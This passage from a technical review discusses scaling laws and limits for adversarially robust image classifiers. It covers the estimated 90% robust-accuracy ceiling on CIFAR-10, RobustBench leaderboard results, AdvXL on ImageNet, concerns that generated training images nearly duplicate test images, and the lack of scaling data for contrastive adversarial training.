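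The exponents depend on data quality. With the lowest-quality images (FID 35.54), another fitting method gave exponents of 0.73 for network size and 0.27 for dataset size, because adding more low-quality images helps little. These results all come from wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, so someone working with transformers or larger images can reuse the method but would have to fit new constants.

### Why the ceiling is near 90%

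Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching the ceiling of 90% robust accuracy would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest GPUs available in 2024. They suspect that the remaining 10% is unattainable, because an attack of size 8/255 on a very robust network can change what a small picture appears to show.

Three members of Bartoldson and colleagues' research group classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the record network. Assuming they would have classified all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy was 90.46%. The group judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the picture no longer matched its label. Without those 727 images, the network's accuracy is 79.49%.

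The close match between the human score and the fitted ceiling may be partly luck, because the sample was only three colleagues and the attack had targeted the network, not them. But the invalid images make 100% unattainable on this benchmark, which is a problem for anyone setting a target.

### The best current results

In April 2026, the record network from 2024 was still first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, with 73.71% robust accuracy. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to that network after training, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under an attack adapted to it. Habibi and colleagues reported 76.63% for their oscillator network, but its score also fell below the record under a different attack.

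The two years without a clear improvement are consistent with both scaling laws, which predict that even a tenfold larger run would gain only about two points. Another possible explanation is that nobody has thought such a run worth paying for.

Wu and colleagues reached 71.54% accuracy on ImageNet-1K under AutoAttack in October 2025 by scaling up generated data and networks. If they used the customary perturbation budget of 4/255, their result is half a percentage point higher than AdvXL's.

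No one has published a comparable scaling law for ImageNet, but the AdvXL runs give a rough idea. From the smallest to the largest run in the table above, compute rose 77-fold and robust accuracy rose 15.7 points, or about 8 points for each tenfold increase in compute. That is more than three times the rate predicted for CIFAR-10. The rate will probably fall as robust accuracy approaches its ceiling, because the AdvXL runs started from a much less developed baseline and added real, varied images along with compute.

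### Do generated images resemble the test set too closely?

Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, argue that large generated datasets inflate robustness scores. A generator that produces tens of millions of images will produce some that are nearly the same as test images, so the network in effect trains on near-copies of the test. They offer three pieces of evidence:

- Generated datasets are more similar to the test set than the original training images are, when one compares the features a network extracts.
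- The test images that gain the most robustness are those with the most similar generated images.
- Training on a small fraction of the generated images, such as the 1% most similar ones, can give about the same robustness as training on all of them.

No one seems to have published a reply to the objection. Pan and Yao repeat it and exclude generated data from their FastAT Benchmark, but this is not independent support, because both also worked on the earlier paper.

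The first two findings have an innocent explanation. The generator learns from training images, not test images, and a good generator should produce images like those in the test set. Fifty million new real photographs of the same kind would also include close matches to test images, and training a network on them would make it more robust in the ordinary sense. The realism experiment in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* also fits this explanation.

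The 1% result is the most striking, but it depends on choosing images by their similarity to the test set, which uses information about the test. It shows that those images are enough to get a high score on this particular test, not that they explain the score of a network trained on the full set. A better check would be to attack the record networks on newly collected photographs of the same ten classes and see whether they lose more accuracy than networks trained without generated data.

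Until someone does that, it is safest to treat gains from generated images as upper estimates. The objection matters most when comparing training methods, since a method that used 50 million extra images has an advantage unrelated to its attack or loss. It matters less for AdvXL, whose extra images are real, although web collections can also contain near-copies of test images.

### No scaling law for contrastive adversarial training

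No comparable study exists for contrastive adversarial training without labels. The largest runs, such as ACL on a 5% coreset of ImageNet-1K, are too few and too small to fit a scaling law to.

AdvXL comes closest, because it trains on attacked web images and their captions with a contrastive loss like CLIP's. But captions carry much of the information that labels do, and the final stage trains on ImageNet-1K. The amount of computation also differs, because AdvXL attacks one view of each image and keeps the text encoder frozen. Each image therefore takes $K+1$ passes, as in supervised training.

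*The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares 36 models, some of them contrastive, with training sets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Ten times as much data lowered the success rate of attacks by about 3.2% on average. However, the attacks were random perturbations, masks, corruptions and changes of style, none of which follow the network's gradients, so an encoder that resists them all can still fail completely under PGD.

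The number of passes and a short trial are enough to estimate how long a large label-free run will take, but not how robust the resulting model will be. The scaling exponents from supervised training may not apply, because contrastive encoders keep improving over 1,000 epochs on the same images, while supervised networks need new images to benefit from training that long. It would be sensible to start with a few ACL or DeACL runs at different network sizes and on different fractions of the data.
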